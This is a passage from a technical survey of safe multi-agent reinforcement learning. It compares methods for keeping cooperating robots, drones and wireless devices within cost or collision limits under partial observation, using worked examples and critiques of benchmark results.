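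The test used seven simulated buildings with solar panels and batteries. The buildings' average draw from the grid could be at most 27% of peak demand, or 47.1 kilowatt-hours per step, and they had to meet all their demand eventually. They drew 44.9 kilowatt-hours and met the limit in all ten runs. Their energy bill was 0.09% higher than under a central controller that knew the total draw. The grid draw was almost identical under both, as expected, because buildings that meet all their demand draw roughly the same average amount however they schedule it.

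Without the exchange, the buildings stayed under the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. Two of the seven buildings needed twice as much power as the others, but each building compared its draw with an equal seventh of the limit, so the multipliers of these two rose to their cap of 15. With averaging, the slack in the other five buildings offset the excess of these two. The agents also converged to a common multiplier in a simulation with 1,000 agents.

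The coordination-graph method, also by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, has no such averaging. Each agent updates its own multiplier after every episode, using only its own safety score. That is a natural choice if each agent has its own limit, but the buildings example shows how it can go wrong when agents with unequal needs share a limit.

### Policies that see only nearby agents

In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each agent has its own local state, and its policy uses only the states of agents in its $k$-hop neighbourhood, those at most $k$ links away. No agent needs to see the full state. If twenty robots form a line, a robot in the middle uses three robots' states (including its own) at $k=1$ and nine at $k=4$.

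In each training iteration, the agents run their current policies and share the recorded states and actions within their neighbourhoods. Each agent then updates its multiplier and sends it to the agents in its neighbourhood, along with its critics' estimates for the recorded steps. To improve its policy, an agent adds up the rewards and multiplier-weighted costs of its neighbourhood and ignores agents further away. After training, the agents still have to exchange states at every step, because their policies use their neighbours' states.

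The error from ignoring distant agents depends on how quickly influence fades. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest total change in the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state that agent $j$'s state and action can cause. It ranges from 0, for no influence, to 2, for complete control. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the number of links between the two agents, the assumption is that some decay factor $\varphi<1$ satisfies, for every agent $i$,

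$$\sum_j \frac{M_{ij}}{\varphi^{\,\ell_{ij}}}<\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\varphi^{\ell_{ij}}$ gives distant influences more weight, so they have to be small. Ying and colleagues prove that the error in each agent's gradient is then at most a constant times $\varphi^k$. With a decay factor of $\varphi = 0.5$, increasing $k$ from 1 hop to 4 reduces $\varphi^k$ from 0.5 to 0.0625, or to one eighth. Their measure of distance from a stationary point uses squares, so the corresponding term falls to one sixty-fourth.

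The constant grows with the largest multiplier. At a multiplier of 9, the error bound is ten times as large as at zero, so the gradients are least reliable when a limit is hard to meet. A larger neighbourhood also makes learning harder. If each robot has ten possible states, three robots have 1,000 combinations and nine have a billion. The same difficulty affects Scal-MAPPO-L, a 2024 method that also uses neighbourhoods.

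Congestion can break the assumption. Suppose each agent controls one junction on a one-way road, and whether a junction is blocked depends entirely on whether the next one ahead was blocked a step earlier. The junction ahead has an influence of 2, and the condition becomes $2/\varphi<2/\gamma$, so the decay factor must be greater than $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, going from 1 hop to 4 reduces the error term by less than 3%. A distant blockage still has its full effect when it reaches a junction, and matters less only because discounting gives later costs less weight. If a junction has two exits and a blockage at either one can block it, the sum is at least 4 and no decay factor works.

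The sum also includes each agent's influence on itself. For a robot whose next position depends on its current one, that influence is 2, because a robot at one end of the warehouse cannot be at the other end a step later. At $\gamma=0.99$, this leaves about 0.02 for the influence of all the other robots combined. The theorem therefore covers very few cases in which robots block one another, although the method may still work there.

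As before, the guarantee is that some iteration comes close to a stationary point, and the multipliers are capped, so the limits may not hold. The rule for setting multipliers also causes violations. In each iteration, the method sets an agent's multiplier to a large constant times the amount by which the agent currently exceeds its limit, ignoring the multiplier's previous value. An agent that meets its limit therefore has a multiplier of zero, so one that needs a positive multiplier to restrain it will settle slightly above its limit. A larger constant makes this excess smaller.

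In one test, twenty simulated pistons worked together to move a ball. Each piston could see the ball only when it was nearby. The pistons learned in fewer iterations with $k=3$ than with $k=1$, but reached comparable results. The limits in this test required each piston to visit a wide enough variety of states, so they encouraged exploration and did not measure harm. On two tasks with ordinary cost limits, the method outperformed both centralised and decentralised versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

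### Sharing only a list of limits

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) reduces communication further. In this problem, wireless devices can process data themselves, wait, or offload the work to a shared server. Each device sees only its battery level and the time since it last processed data. Offloading is attractive for a single device, but the server slows down for everyone if too many devices offload at once.

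Each device $i$ has a limit $\theta_i$ on how often it may offload, and all devices know the full list of limits. A device assumes that the others use their limits in full. When it offloads, it therefore expects

$$1+\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j$$

devices at the server, and it works out its delay from that number without observing anyone else. What remains is a single-agent problem with a cost that the device can count for itself.

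Learning proceeds at three speeds. Each device learns a policy for its current multiplier and adjusts the multiplier more slowly, while its limit stays fixed. The devices then update the list of limits together. A device's multiplier measures how much it would gain from a slightly higher limit, and the devices weigh this gain against the extra delay for the others. Suppose a device would gain 2 points per unit of extra offloading. If three other devices each offload half the time, and each loses 1 point when another device joins it at the server, the extra delay takes away 1.5 points in total, so the limit should rise. In effect, the devices can trade limits, which would have helped the two robots with separate limits of 5.

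In their experiments, Fox and colleagues estimated both effects by changing the limits slightly and repeating the learning. This takes three policy evaluations per device for each update, however many devices there are. They don't settle how the devices would combine the results in practice, but suggest either broadcasts from the server or averaging among the devices.

Using the expected number of devices gives the exact average delay cost if the cost grows in proportion to the number of other devices at the server. Suppose instead that the cost is the square of that number, and that two other devices each offload half the time, independently. The expected number of others is 1, so the estimated cost is 1. The true average is 1.5, because one other device is there half the time, at a cost of 1, and both are there a quarter of the time, at a cost of 4. Fox and colleagues bound this error and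 prove that the list of limits converges to a local optimum of the approximate problem.

The method was compared with independent learners and with MAPPO, which trains centrally, on simulated systems with up to 50 devices. Each result is an average over 15 randomly generated environments. Devices using the method started with limits of zero and updated them only five times, yet they did better than the independent learners at every system size. In the larger systems, the independent learners offloaded so much that they did worse than devices that never offloaded. MAPPO was competitive in small systems but fell behind as the number of devices grew. With ten devices, it needed about six times as much training to do comparably well. A single central learner that controlled every device worked with ten devices, but with twenty its total cost was about fifteen times that of never offloading.

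The limits in this study serve to coordinate the devices, and exceeding one for a while does no lasting harm. Fox and colleagues therefore report rewards and how often the devices offload, but not the share of devices that exceeded their limits. The approach also relies on each limit covering only the device's own actions. A robot could not predict how many collisions it will have from a list of the other robots' limits, because collisions depend on where the others are.

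The table compares the five methods. In the first two, the trained agents need no messages, but only because each one sees the full state.

| Method | Exchanged in training | Exchanged in execution | Kind of limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Copies of all policies, and gradient trackers, every iteration | Nothing | Each agent's own discounted total | Approaches a stationary point, which may exceed the limits |
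| Kahe and Kebriaei | Critic weights and multiplier estimates, every step | Nothing | The team's long-run average | Estimates agree; the limit holds if the multiplier settles inside its range |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Nothing | One multiplier per agent, every step | The team's long-run total per step | Bounded excess, if agents do not affect one another's states |
| Ying and colleagues | States, actions, critic estimates and multipliers within $k$ hops, every iteration | States within $k$ hops, every step | Each agent's own, on how often it visits states and takes actions | Approaches a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as $\varphi^{2k}$ |
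| Fox and colleagues | The list of limits and the results needed to update it, five times in the test | Nothing | Each device's own use of the server | Limits reach a local optimum of an approximate problem |

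## Enforcing limits at every step from local observations

A wireless device that exceeds its limit slows a server temporarily, but two drones that collide cannot make up for it later. Many roboticists therefore reject limits on average cost and require every agent to stay safe at every step. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) even write that real robots always need zero violations.

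A constrained Markov game can express this requirement. If costs are never negative, their average is zero only when every run has zero cost, so a limit of zero rules out all violations. Training agents to meet that limit is the difficult part.

### What a limit of zero does to a multiplier

A multiplier normally rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is room. With a limit of zero there is never any room, and the update becomes

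$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta J_c(\pi),$$

which can only go up. One accidental collision early in training raises the price for good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the size of each policy update grows with the multiplier, so late in training a single violation can change the policy drastically. They link this to sudden drops in performance and to training runs that never settle.

In some problems, no finite multiplier is high enough to enforce the limit. Suppose a robot earns $v$ points for passing a shelf at speed $v$, incurs a cost of $(v-1)^2$ at any speed above 1 metre per second, and has a cost limit of zero. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, its best speed is $v=1+1/(2\lambda)$, which is 1.1 when $\lambda=5$ and 1.01 when $\lambda=50$. The cost is always positive, so the multiplier keeps rising forever. The theorem that a single agent has no duality gap doesn't apply, because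 it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no cost here is below zero.

Very small multiplier steps hide the problem without solving it. Zhang and colleagues found a step size of $10^{-7}$ in the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian, although the published settings of the original experiments give 0.001. With a step size of $10^{-7}$, the multiplier barely moves from its starting value, so the method amounts to a fixed penalty.

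### Def-MARL: a search over one extra number

Zhang and colleagues avoid multipliers altogether. Their method, Def-MARL, treats the task as a loss $J$ to minimise, such as the total distance between the robots and their goals. Let $h$ be the worst safety violation at any step, which is negative if the agents always keep some clearance. The epigraph form of the problem adds a number $z$, an upper bound on the loss, and makes it as small as possible:

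$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\pi)\le0,\quad J(\pi)\le z$$

This has the same solution as the original problem, but it splits into two easier parts. For a fixed $z$, training looks for the policy that minimises

$$\max\{h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some policy is safe and has a loss of at most $z$. The remaining step is to find the smallest $z$ that passes this test.

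Suppose a robot has three routes. The fast one has a loss of 6 but overlaps a shelf by 0.5 metres. The middle one has a loss of 10 and clears every shelf by 0.3 metres. The slow one has a loss of 14 and clears every shelf by 1 metre. The table gives the maximum for each route.

| $z$ | Fast | Middle | Slow | Route with the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Fast |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Middle |
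| 20 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1 | Slow |

When $z$ is 8, the lowest value is positive, so no safe route has a loss that small. The smallest $z$ that works is 10, and it selects the middle route, the best safe one. A high $z$ makes the robot as cautious as possible, and a low one makes it hurry. Because $z$ is subtracted from the loss rather than used as a multiplier, a large $z$ does not inflate the policy updates.

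Def-MARL trains one policy for all values of $z$ by giving it $z$ as an input along with the agent's observation. Each training episode starts with a random $z$, and after every step the algorithm subtracts the loss just incurred from it. A central critic learns the team's future loss, and each agent also has a critic, $V^h_i$, that predicts that agent's worst future violation from its observation and $z$.

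The central critic is not available after training, so the agents need another way to choose $z$. Each agent searches for the smallest value at which its own critic predicts no violation:

$$z_i=\min z'\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^h_i(o_i,z')\le0$$

This is a search over a single number, which a computer can do quickly at every step. The agents then exchange their results and all use the largest. If three robots find that they need 8, 9 and 13, all three act on 13. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same $z$ as a central computation, provided that no two values of $z$ lead to the same loss.

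### When agents keep their numbers to themselves

The theorem requires the exchange because each critic's prediction assumes that all agents act on the same $z$. The robot that needs 13 is safe at 13 if the other two also act on 13. If they act on the less cautious values 8 and 9, they may drive faster than its critic predicts.

This made little difference in the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran six simulated tasks with three agents and three obstacles. The agents had to reach assigned goals, divide goals among themselves, form a shape or a line, pass through a corridor, or spread out while staying connected. The table shows the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, and the loss.

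| Task | Safe, own $z$ | Safe, shared $z$ | Loss, own $z$ | Loss, shared $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goals | 97.9 | 96.9 | 0.196 | 0.214 |
| Divided goals | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.162 | 0.171 |
| Formation | 98.3 | 98.3 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| Line | 98.6 | 98.3 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Corridor | 97.9 | 98.6 | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| Connected spread | 97.9 | 99.0 | 0.324 | 0.339 |

Sharing raised the loss slightly in every task, as expected if all agents adopt the most cautious value. Safety sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, but never by much more than one percentage point. If this test used the same 32 starting positions and three random seeds as the main experiments, one point is about three agents out of 288.

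The agents that did not share $z$ still communicated, however. In Def-MARL an agent's observation includes data that its neighbours send, and messages can travel over several links. The test therefore measures the value of exchanging one extra number among agents that already share what they see. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the exchange of $z$ in their main experiments.

### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

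The main experiments covered eight tasks, including two in which agents jointly control running robots. Def-MARL kept nearly all agents safe at a low loss, using the same settings for every task. Depending on the penalty or the starting multiplier, fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian either were about as safe but had a much higher loss, or did the task well but often violated the limits. A larger step size for the multiplier made MAPPO-Lagrangian's training visibly less stable.

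Some agents still broke a limit meant to allow no violations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned critics and add a buffer. They change $h$ so that it is at least 0.5 when an agent is unsafe and at most $-0.5$ when it is safe, and require a prediction below $-\xi$ instead of below zero. On the line task, 93.4% of agents stayed safe with $\xi=0$, 98.6% with the usual 0.4, and all with 0.5. The loss was about 25% higher at 0.5 than at zero.

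A policy trained with eight agents also worked with 512 at the same density. It kept 99.5% of them safe, which leaves an average of two or three unsafe agents per run.

In hardware tests of Def-MARL, three small Crazyflie drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals without being assigned individual goals. They succeeded from all 16 starting positions, and seven drones did so from all nine. Zhang and colleagues compared this with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the drones and keeps replanning. A central planner never succeeded without a fixed goal for each drone, and succeeded in 87.5% of flights with them. When each drone planned for itself, with a fixed goal and the assumption that the others would hold their current velocity, the success rate was 62.5%.

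In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without coming too close to it or to each other. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in all 16 flights, while drones that planned separately were safe in only seven. Def-MARL also lost sight of the target for less than half as many steps as either planner. Its drones had learned to wait on opposite sides of an obstacle and take turns watching. Def-MARL had no failures in 41 flights, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. The method also does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays.

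### Barrier functions

Def-MARL relies on a learned prediction to keep agents safe. A control barrier function relies on a formula instead. The designer picks a margin $B(s)$ that is positive when the system is safe and forbids any action that makes it shrink too fast:

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\;\ge\;-\eta\,B$$

The constant $\eta$ limits how fast the margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A system that starts safe and always obeys the rule therefore stays safe.

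Suppose two robots drive towards each other along an aisle and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The margin is their distance minus 1. With $\eta=0.5$ per second, the distance between them may shrink by up to 2 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, by up to 0.5 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, and not at all when they are 1 metre apart. This assumes they can change speed instantly. For robots that need time to brake, the margin also has to account for the braking distance.

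A safety filter applies the rule to a learned policy by replacing each proposed action with the nearest one that obeys it. For a pair of robots, the result depends on what each knows about the other's plans. Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart and both plan to drive toward each other at 1 metre per second. If both know this, the smallest joint correction slows each to 0.25. If each wrongly assumes that the other plans to stand still, it calculates that it should drive forward at 0.75 while the other backs away at 0.25. Both then drive forward at 0.75, so they approach each other at 1.5 metres per second, three times the permitted speed.

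A robot can avoid this dependence by assuming the worst about the other robot's next move. It then needs to know only their relative position and motion, but it must keep a larger distance.

### Learned layers above a barrier

A filter keeps robots from colliding but doesn't help them coordinate, so two robots that both obey it may block each other forever. Several recent methods therefore add a learned policy on top of the filter.

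HMARL-CBF, by Ahmad and colleagues, controls each vehicle at two levels. The vehicle first picks a skill, such as a particular manoeuvre, based on its own observation. It then solves a small optimisation problem at every step to set its steering and acceleration, with a barrier for each road user or boundary it observes. A network learns the settings of this problem, including how fast each margin may shrink. The safety theorem assumes that each barrier is satisfied when the vehicle first observes the hazard.

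On five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles in training, 93% to 99% of vehicles reached their destination, compared with 0% to 85% for four methods without barriers. The other 1% to 7% crashed, left the road or ran out of time, so the share that violated a safety limit may be smaller. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the barrier-based lower level with an ordinary controller, no vehicles reached their destination on four of the layouts, and 14% did at the intersection.

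Solving an optimisation problem for every vehicle at every step is slow. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, from June 2026, replaces it with a direct formula. The upper level sets each agent a nearby target every eight steps. The lower level records the unused room under each limit and removes any part of the agent's planned motion that is inconsistent with that record. The formula slows the shrinking of the unused room as it approaches zero, as a barrier does. Training took about 9 hours, compared with an estimated 137 using the optimisation.

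With both levels, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe in six simulated tasks with three agents. With the lower level alone, 96.9% to 99.6% stayed safe, but agents often got stuck. In one drone task, adding the learned upper level raised the share of agents that reached their goals safely from 43% to 94%.

The theorem behind the method guarantees no violations, but only under assumptions that the simulated agents don't fully meet. The simulation runs in discrete time steps, and each agent considers only the three nearest objects and estimates their motion with some error. For an agent moving in a plane, the theorem also covers at most two limits at the point of violation, so a robot surrounded by three others may have no exact solution. The theorem also assumes that the motors can produce whatever action the formula gives.

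The theorem also seems to require more information than it states. It assumes that an agent observes only its neighbours' positions and velocities, but how fast the margin shrinks also depends on the neighbours' current accelerations, because the required distance includes the braking distance, which depends on closing speed.

### When avoiding one vehicle means hitting another

Barriers for pairs of agents may conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis, which turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. Any two could avoid a near-collision if the third were absent, but with all three present, they come too close even though each is trying to avoid the others. Control theorists call such a state a leaky corner, and finding all of them is computationally infeasible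 for more than a few vehicles.

Choi and colleagues instead compute in advance how far apart one vehicle can keep itself from another, even if the other behaves as badly as possible. Beyond a certain distance, called the conflict range, it can always keep the required separation. A vehicle with only one other inside this range can cooperate with that one, while the rest are far enough away to stay clear on their own.

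The learned policy is penalised when two or more other vehicles are inside the range and approaching. A filter below the policy corrects each vehicle's action, accounting only for the most urgent neighbour. To keep the policy from becoming overly conservative, training starts without the filter and then gradually raises the required separation from zero.

Each vehicle's sensors must reach beyond the conflict range. For air taxis that must stay at least 2,200 feet (670 metres) apart, the conflict range is about 1.4 kilometres, and the simulated sensors reach 5 kilometres. The small drones in the tests must stay at least 0.5 metres apart, with a conflict range of 1 metre and a sensor range of 4 metres.

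In a simulation with eight drones, twice as many as in training, the method had no near-collisions. Drones with learned barriers were too close together 9.1% of the time, and those with a simpler hand-made barrier 8.8%. The method's advantage comes partly from using an exact model of the drones, which the learned barriers did not use.

The air taxis did have near-collisions. When eight of them merged into one corridor, they were too close together in 0.021% of the recorded data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without any safety measures. Where two corridors crossed, with 16 vehicles, the figures were nearly equal at 0.056% and 0.058%, although the average trip was a third shorter. These percentages are small because they are shares of recorded moments, not of flights. If every vehicle was recorded once a second, 0.056% is about six vehicle-seconds of near-collision per run.

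Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles. Even if one vehicle has no conflict, its neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with one another. In the tests with real drones, a motion-capture system supplied the positions instead of the drones' own sensors.

### Shields, central and local

A safety filter is one kind of shield, which checks each chosen action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Other shields use a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states and list the permitted actions for each state. Designers usually build the shield before learning starts, so it also protects the agents during training. Zhang and colleagues note that building a shield takes expert knowledge, and that shielded agents may deadlock because the shield's objective differs from the policy's.

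A central shield receives the full state and every agent's proposed action. If two robots wait at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, the shield only has to forbid both from entering at once, which leaves three permitted combinations of entering and waiting. With twenty robots and five actions each, it would have to classify about $10^{14}$ combinations in every state.

Agents that cannot consult a central shield need local shields, and every combination of actions those shields permit must be safe. In the aisle, the two robots cannot both be free to enter or wait, because both might enter. If one robot's shield permits either action, the other's must permit only waiting. Splitting the shield therefore rules out a safe option, in which the second robot enters while the first waits.

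In 2022, Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis published an algorithm for splitting a central shield. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, count it among the field's pioneering works. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that build shields automatically but scale poorly to large problems.

Partial views restrict local shields further, because a shield must permit the same actions in all states that look the same to its agent. If robot A has priority and B cannot see the far end of the aisle, B is never allowed to enter, even when A is nowhere near. A timetable would let both use the aisle if their clocks agree and each leaves before its turn ends.

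Sometimes no action is safe in all the states that look the same to an agent. For example, a robot in a single-lane aisle has to drive on if another robot is about to hit it from behind, but has to stop if one is standing in front of it. If it can't see whether either robot is there, its shield can't permit any action.

### Hazards out of sight

All of these methods assume that agents notice a hazard while a safe action still exists. Sensor range alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose two robots are moving towards each other, each at 2 metres per second, and can each slow down by 1 metre per second every second. Together they need 4 metres to stop, plus the 1 metre that must remain between them. Sensors that reach 5 metres are enough in an open hall, but at a corner the robots may first see each other when they are 3 metres apart.

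By then it is too late to keep the required distance, and a theorem that assumes a safe start no longer applies. To be safe, both robots would have to approach the corner at no more than about 1.4 metres per second. A barrier computed from observed robots doesn't impose this limit, because neither robot has observed the other yet. The designer would have to treat every blind corner as if a robot might come round it, which slows the fleet even when the aisles are empty.

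An experiment by Ahmad and colleagues gives some idea of how much missed hazards reduce success. When they randomly switched off the barriers for the edges of the road half of the time, success fell from 99% to 55% in a bottleneck, from 99% to 60% on a roundabout, and from 97% to 80% at an intersection. The vehicles' upper level could still observe the edges, so success might fall further if the edges were completely hidden.

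Def-MARL has a less visible form of the same problem. Its critic predicts an agent's worst future violation from the agent's own view, but that violation may depend on something outside it. Training by regression, in its usual form, produces an average over the states that look alike. Consider the blind robot at a crossing that another vehicle blocks on 10% of trips, and suppose that $h$ is 0.5 after a collision and $-0.5$ otherwise. The average for a robot that always crosses is

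$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-0.5)=-0.4,$$

which just passes the test at the usual buffer of 0.4. A method designed for zero violations would then accept a collision on every tenth trip. A buffer of 0.5 would reject it.

### States with no way out

Li and Azizan address the other half of the assumption, that a safe action exists. They argue that many methods wrongly treat every state without a current violation as safe. A robot that is 2 metres from a wall and needs 3 metres to stop has not violated a limit yet, but it will hit the wall. Seeking reward in such states makes no sense, so the agents should learn which states still allow them to avoid a violation.

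The method gives each agent a task policy and a safety policy. The safety policy ignores reward and tries to maximize the smallest future safety margin. The states from which the team's safety policies avoid every violation form a controlled invariant set, a region that the agents can stay in indefinitely. Inside this set, the task policy may take any action that leaves the safety policies able to keep the team safe. Outside it, the agents follow their safety policies to limit violations and return to the set if they can.

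The agents improve their safety policies one at a time to keep the computation manageable. With twenty robots and five actions each, one improvement in one state takes 100 evaluations instead of $10^{14}$. However, the method may miss part of the safe region. Suppose two robots are about to meet and both plan to swerve towards a pillar. If only one changes sides, they hit each other, so neither robot can improve the outcome alone. The method may then classify the state as unsafe, although both robots could pass safely by changing sides together.

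Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a point where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy while keeping to safe actions. They also developed a neural-network version and report much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods. But their theory assumes that every agent sees the full state, which it needs to know whether it is inside the safe region. A robot that approaches a blind corner at 2 metres per second is inside the safe region if the aisle beyond is empty and outside it if another robot is coming the other way. Its observation is the same in both cases, so it cannot tell which of its two policies to follow.

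## Experiments on whether limits hold without shared observations

A robot that cannot tell whether it is inside the safe region can still respect its limit if it learns to be cautious everywhere. Experiments can either remove communication after training or train the robots without it, and the results may differ. Suppose the two robots that carry a load together may have accidents on at most 1% of trips, and that cutting their radio link after training raises accidents from 0.4% of trips to 3.6%. If they were instead trained without a link, they could learn to carry the load on about 28% of trips, fixed in advance, and stay parked on the rest. They would then meet the limit but make far fewer deliveries.

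### What agents in the standard tests see

Many of the results for MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and their successors come from tests on walking robots from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a test suite that *FACMAC* (2020) introduced. The suite represents a robot's body as a graph, with joints as vertices and body segments as edges, and gives each agent some of the joints. A setting controls how far along the graph an agent can see, and the designer can also withhold whole categories of data, so the same robot can be used to test agents with partial or full views.

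Researchers have treated the benchmark as both fully and partially observable. *MA2QL* (2022) lists its two-agent runner, three-agent hopper and 17-agent humanoid as fully observable, and its walker, swimmer and four-legged robot as partially observable. In *FP3O* (2023), each agent of a two-agent walker receives 11 numbers, compared with 19 in an earlier study that gave each agent a full view.

The setting that controls how much each agent observes can mean different things. In *MA2QL*, it is the number of nearest agents that an agent can observe, so at a value of 1, each agent in a two-agent robot can observe the other's half. If it is a distance on *FACMAC*'s graph, a value of 1 adds only the joints next to the agent's own, so the agent that moves the back leg cannot observe the front foot. The version documented in Farama Foundation's *MaMuJoCo (Multi-Agent MuJoCo)* uses 1 by default.

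Gu and colleagues built their safety tasks on this suite and trained agents that act on observations. They do not report the observation distance, or whether an agent sees the walls and bombs that determine its cost. The documentation for their robot-arm tasks, *Safe Multi Agent Robosuite*, describes them as partially observable. Gu and colleagues also write that the arms can keep working when communication is limited or faulty, but their experiments include no communication faults.

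In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji and colleagues also created agents by dividing single robots into parts, following Multi-Agent MuJoCo. In the velocity tasks, the cost depends on the robot's speed, which all its agents share. A robot that lies still meets any speed limit, even if its agents observe nothing.

A low cost in these tests is therefore good evidence that several agents can learn to move one body within a limit, but weak evidence about agents with separate views. *SMACv2* (2022) makes a similar criticism of SMAC, a popular set of combat tasks without cost limits. SMAC hides part of the state from each agent, but the agent can still see most of what it needs. *SMACv2* also reports results for an open-loop policy, which ignores what the agents observe. The same check would be useful for cost limits, because if agents that ignore their observations can meet a limit and still earn a good reward,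 the task cannot show whether limited sight makes limits harder to meet.

### Training with and without messages

Patel and Truong kept the task, the limit and most of the algorithm fixed and changed how agents communicate. Co2PO adjusts the risk threshold for posting a message to the blackboard so that agents post on about 5% of steps. Patel and Truong trained one version in which agents post at every step and another without the blackboard. The table gives the reward of the best checkpoint (saved policy) that met the limit of 25, averaged over three seeds.

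| Version | Two-legged runner, 2 agents | Four-legged robot, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages when risk is high | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| Messages at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No messages | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, no messages | 1,904 | 1,374 |

All four versions finished within the limit on average, so training found local policies that met it on both tasks. Without messages, Co2PO earned almost the same reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the messages probably account for its advantage. More messages did not help, and on the four-legged robot, agents that posted at every step earned less than agents that never posted.

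Patel and Truong retrained the agents for each version, so the comparison shows what agents can learn without a channel. It does not test what happens when agents lose a blackboard they have learned to rely on.

The average costs are also uncertain because there were only three seeds. On the two-agent runner, Co2PO's final cost was 15.2, with a standard deviation of 6.5 across seeds. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 ± 16, which extends above the limit. Co2PO's intervals also extend above the limit on two of the other three walking tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian's interval on the runner is about 1.1 ± 1.3, so the evidence that agents can meet the limit without messages is stronger than the evidence that Co2PO meets it.

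The results are even more uncertain for the version without a trained risk predictor. Its cost on the four-legged robot is 28, with an interval of about ±54 over three runs, which is too wide to tell whether it breaks the limit.

Rewards have a similar problem, since picking the best checkpoint that met the limit favours methods whose results fluctuate and can score highly in one lucky evaluation. At the end of training on the four-legged robot with four agents, Co2PO earned 1,308 and MAPPO-Lagrangian 1,253, with standard deviations above 100.

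The baseline, MAPPO-Lagrangian, was also at a disadvantage. Patel and Truong used a published library's standard settings for it, which is a reasonable way to avoid biased tuning. But those settings left it far below its safety limit, and tuning it to run closer to that limit might have closed the gap in reward. The learning rate for its policies was also less than a fifth of Co2PO's.

Two details make the study harder to reproduce. Patel and Truong list a risk prediction of eight steps ahead among their settings, but the average cost and reward in their main results match the three-step version in their comparison of different horizons. They also define the limit on a discounted total with a discount factor of 0.96. A cost of 1 at every step then adds up to

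$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.96^{t}=\frac{1}{1-0.96}=25,$$

so if no step costs more than 1, every policy meets the limit as defined. The scores use undiscounted totals, which do test it.

### When nobody meets the limit

The navigation tasks are more like the warehouse because separate robots move through a shared space. In these tasks, removing the blackboard raised both the reward and the cost, while posting messages at every step lowered the cost. Messages may have made the robots somewhat safer, but the cost stayed above the limit in every version.

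At the first level with hazards, HAPPO, which ignores cost, had the lowest final cost of the five main methods. It averaged 47, compared with 56 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, the next lowest, and also earned by far the most reward. At the next level, HAPPO had the highest cost, at 87. Constrained training did not reliably reduce costs on these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about what the robots could have achieved with better information.

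The limit may not have been achievable. If the robots start clear of the hazards, they could meet it by standing still, which requires no observations. Yet 100% of evaluation episodes exceeded the limit under every method. These percentages probably include early training, because MAPPO's figure for the two-agent runner was only 71% although its final cost averaged 667. If so, the navigation robots exceeded the limit even before they had learned to walk properly. They may have stumbled into hazards, or the layout may have made some cost unavoidable. Running the task with motionless robots would help to distinguish these explanations.

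### Wider neighbourhoods

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied how many neighbours each agent gets information from. They prove that agents with $k$-hop policies, which use information only from agents up to $k$ links away, can improve the reward and stay within their limits by updating one at a time, provided that agents' influence on each other fades with distance. Their practical method, Scal-MAPPO-L, is a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian without central training.

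They tested it on three kinds of robot from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, including the four-legged robot with four agents. According to their conference slides, performance improved considerably at $k=3$ and above, where it approached or exceeded MAPPO-Lagrangian's on some tasks. They conclude that agents that learn from local interactions can still satisfy their limits.

If $k$ counts links between agents, then at $k=3$ each agent on the four-legged robot uses information from the whole team, because no agent in a connected network of four is more than three links from any other. The improvement would then be evidence that a narrower view does reduce performance. "Performance" also combines two outcomes that need to be measured separately to assess safety, since agents with a narrow view might earn less reward while staying within the limit, or might exceed it.

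A single body is also poorly suited to testing whether agents' influence on each other fades with distance. If one leg slips, the torso tilts, which affects every other leg almost at once.

The piston task of Ying and colleagues fits the assumption better, because each piston mainly affects the ball when the ball is near. Wizwand's benchmark page *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Pistonball 10 agents* lists violation figures, without units, for four methods on this task.

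| Method | Information | Violation figure |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Global | 6.9 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, decentralised | Local | 9.3 |
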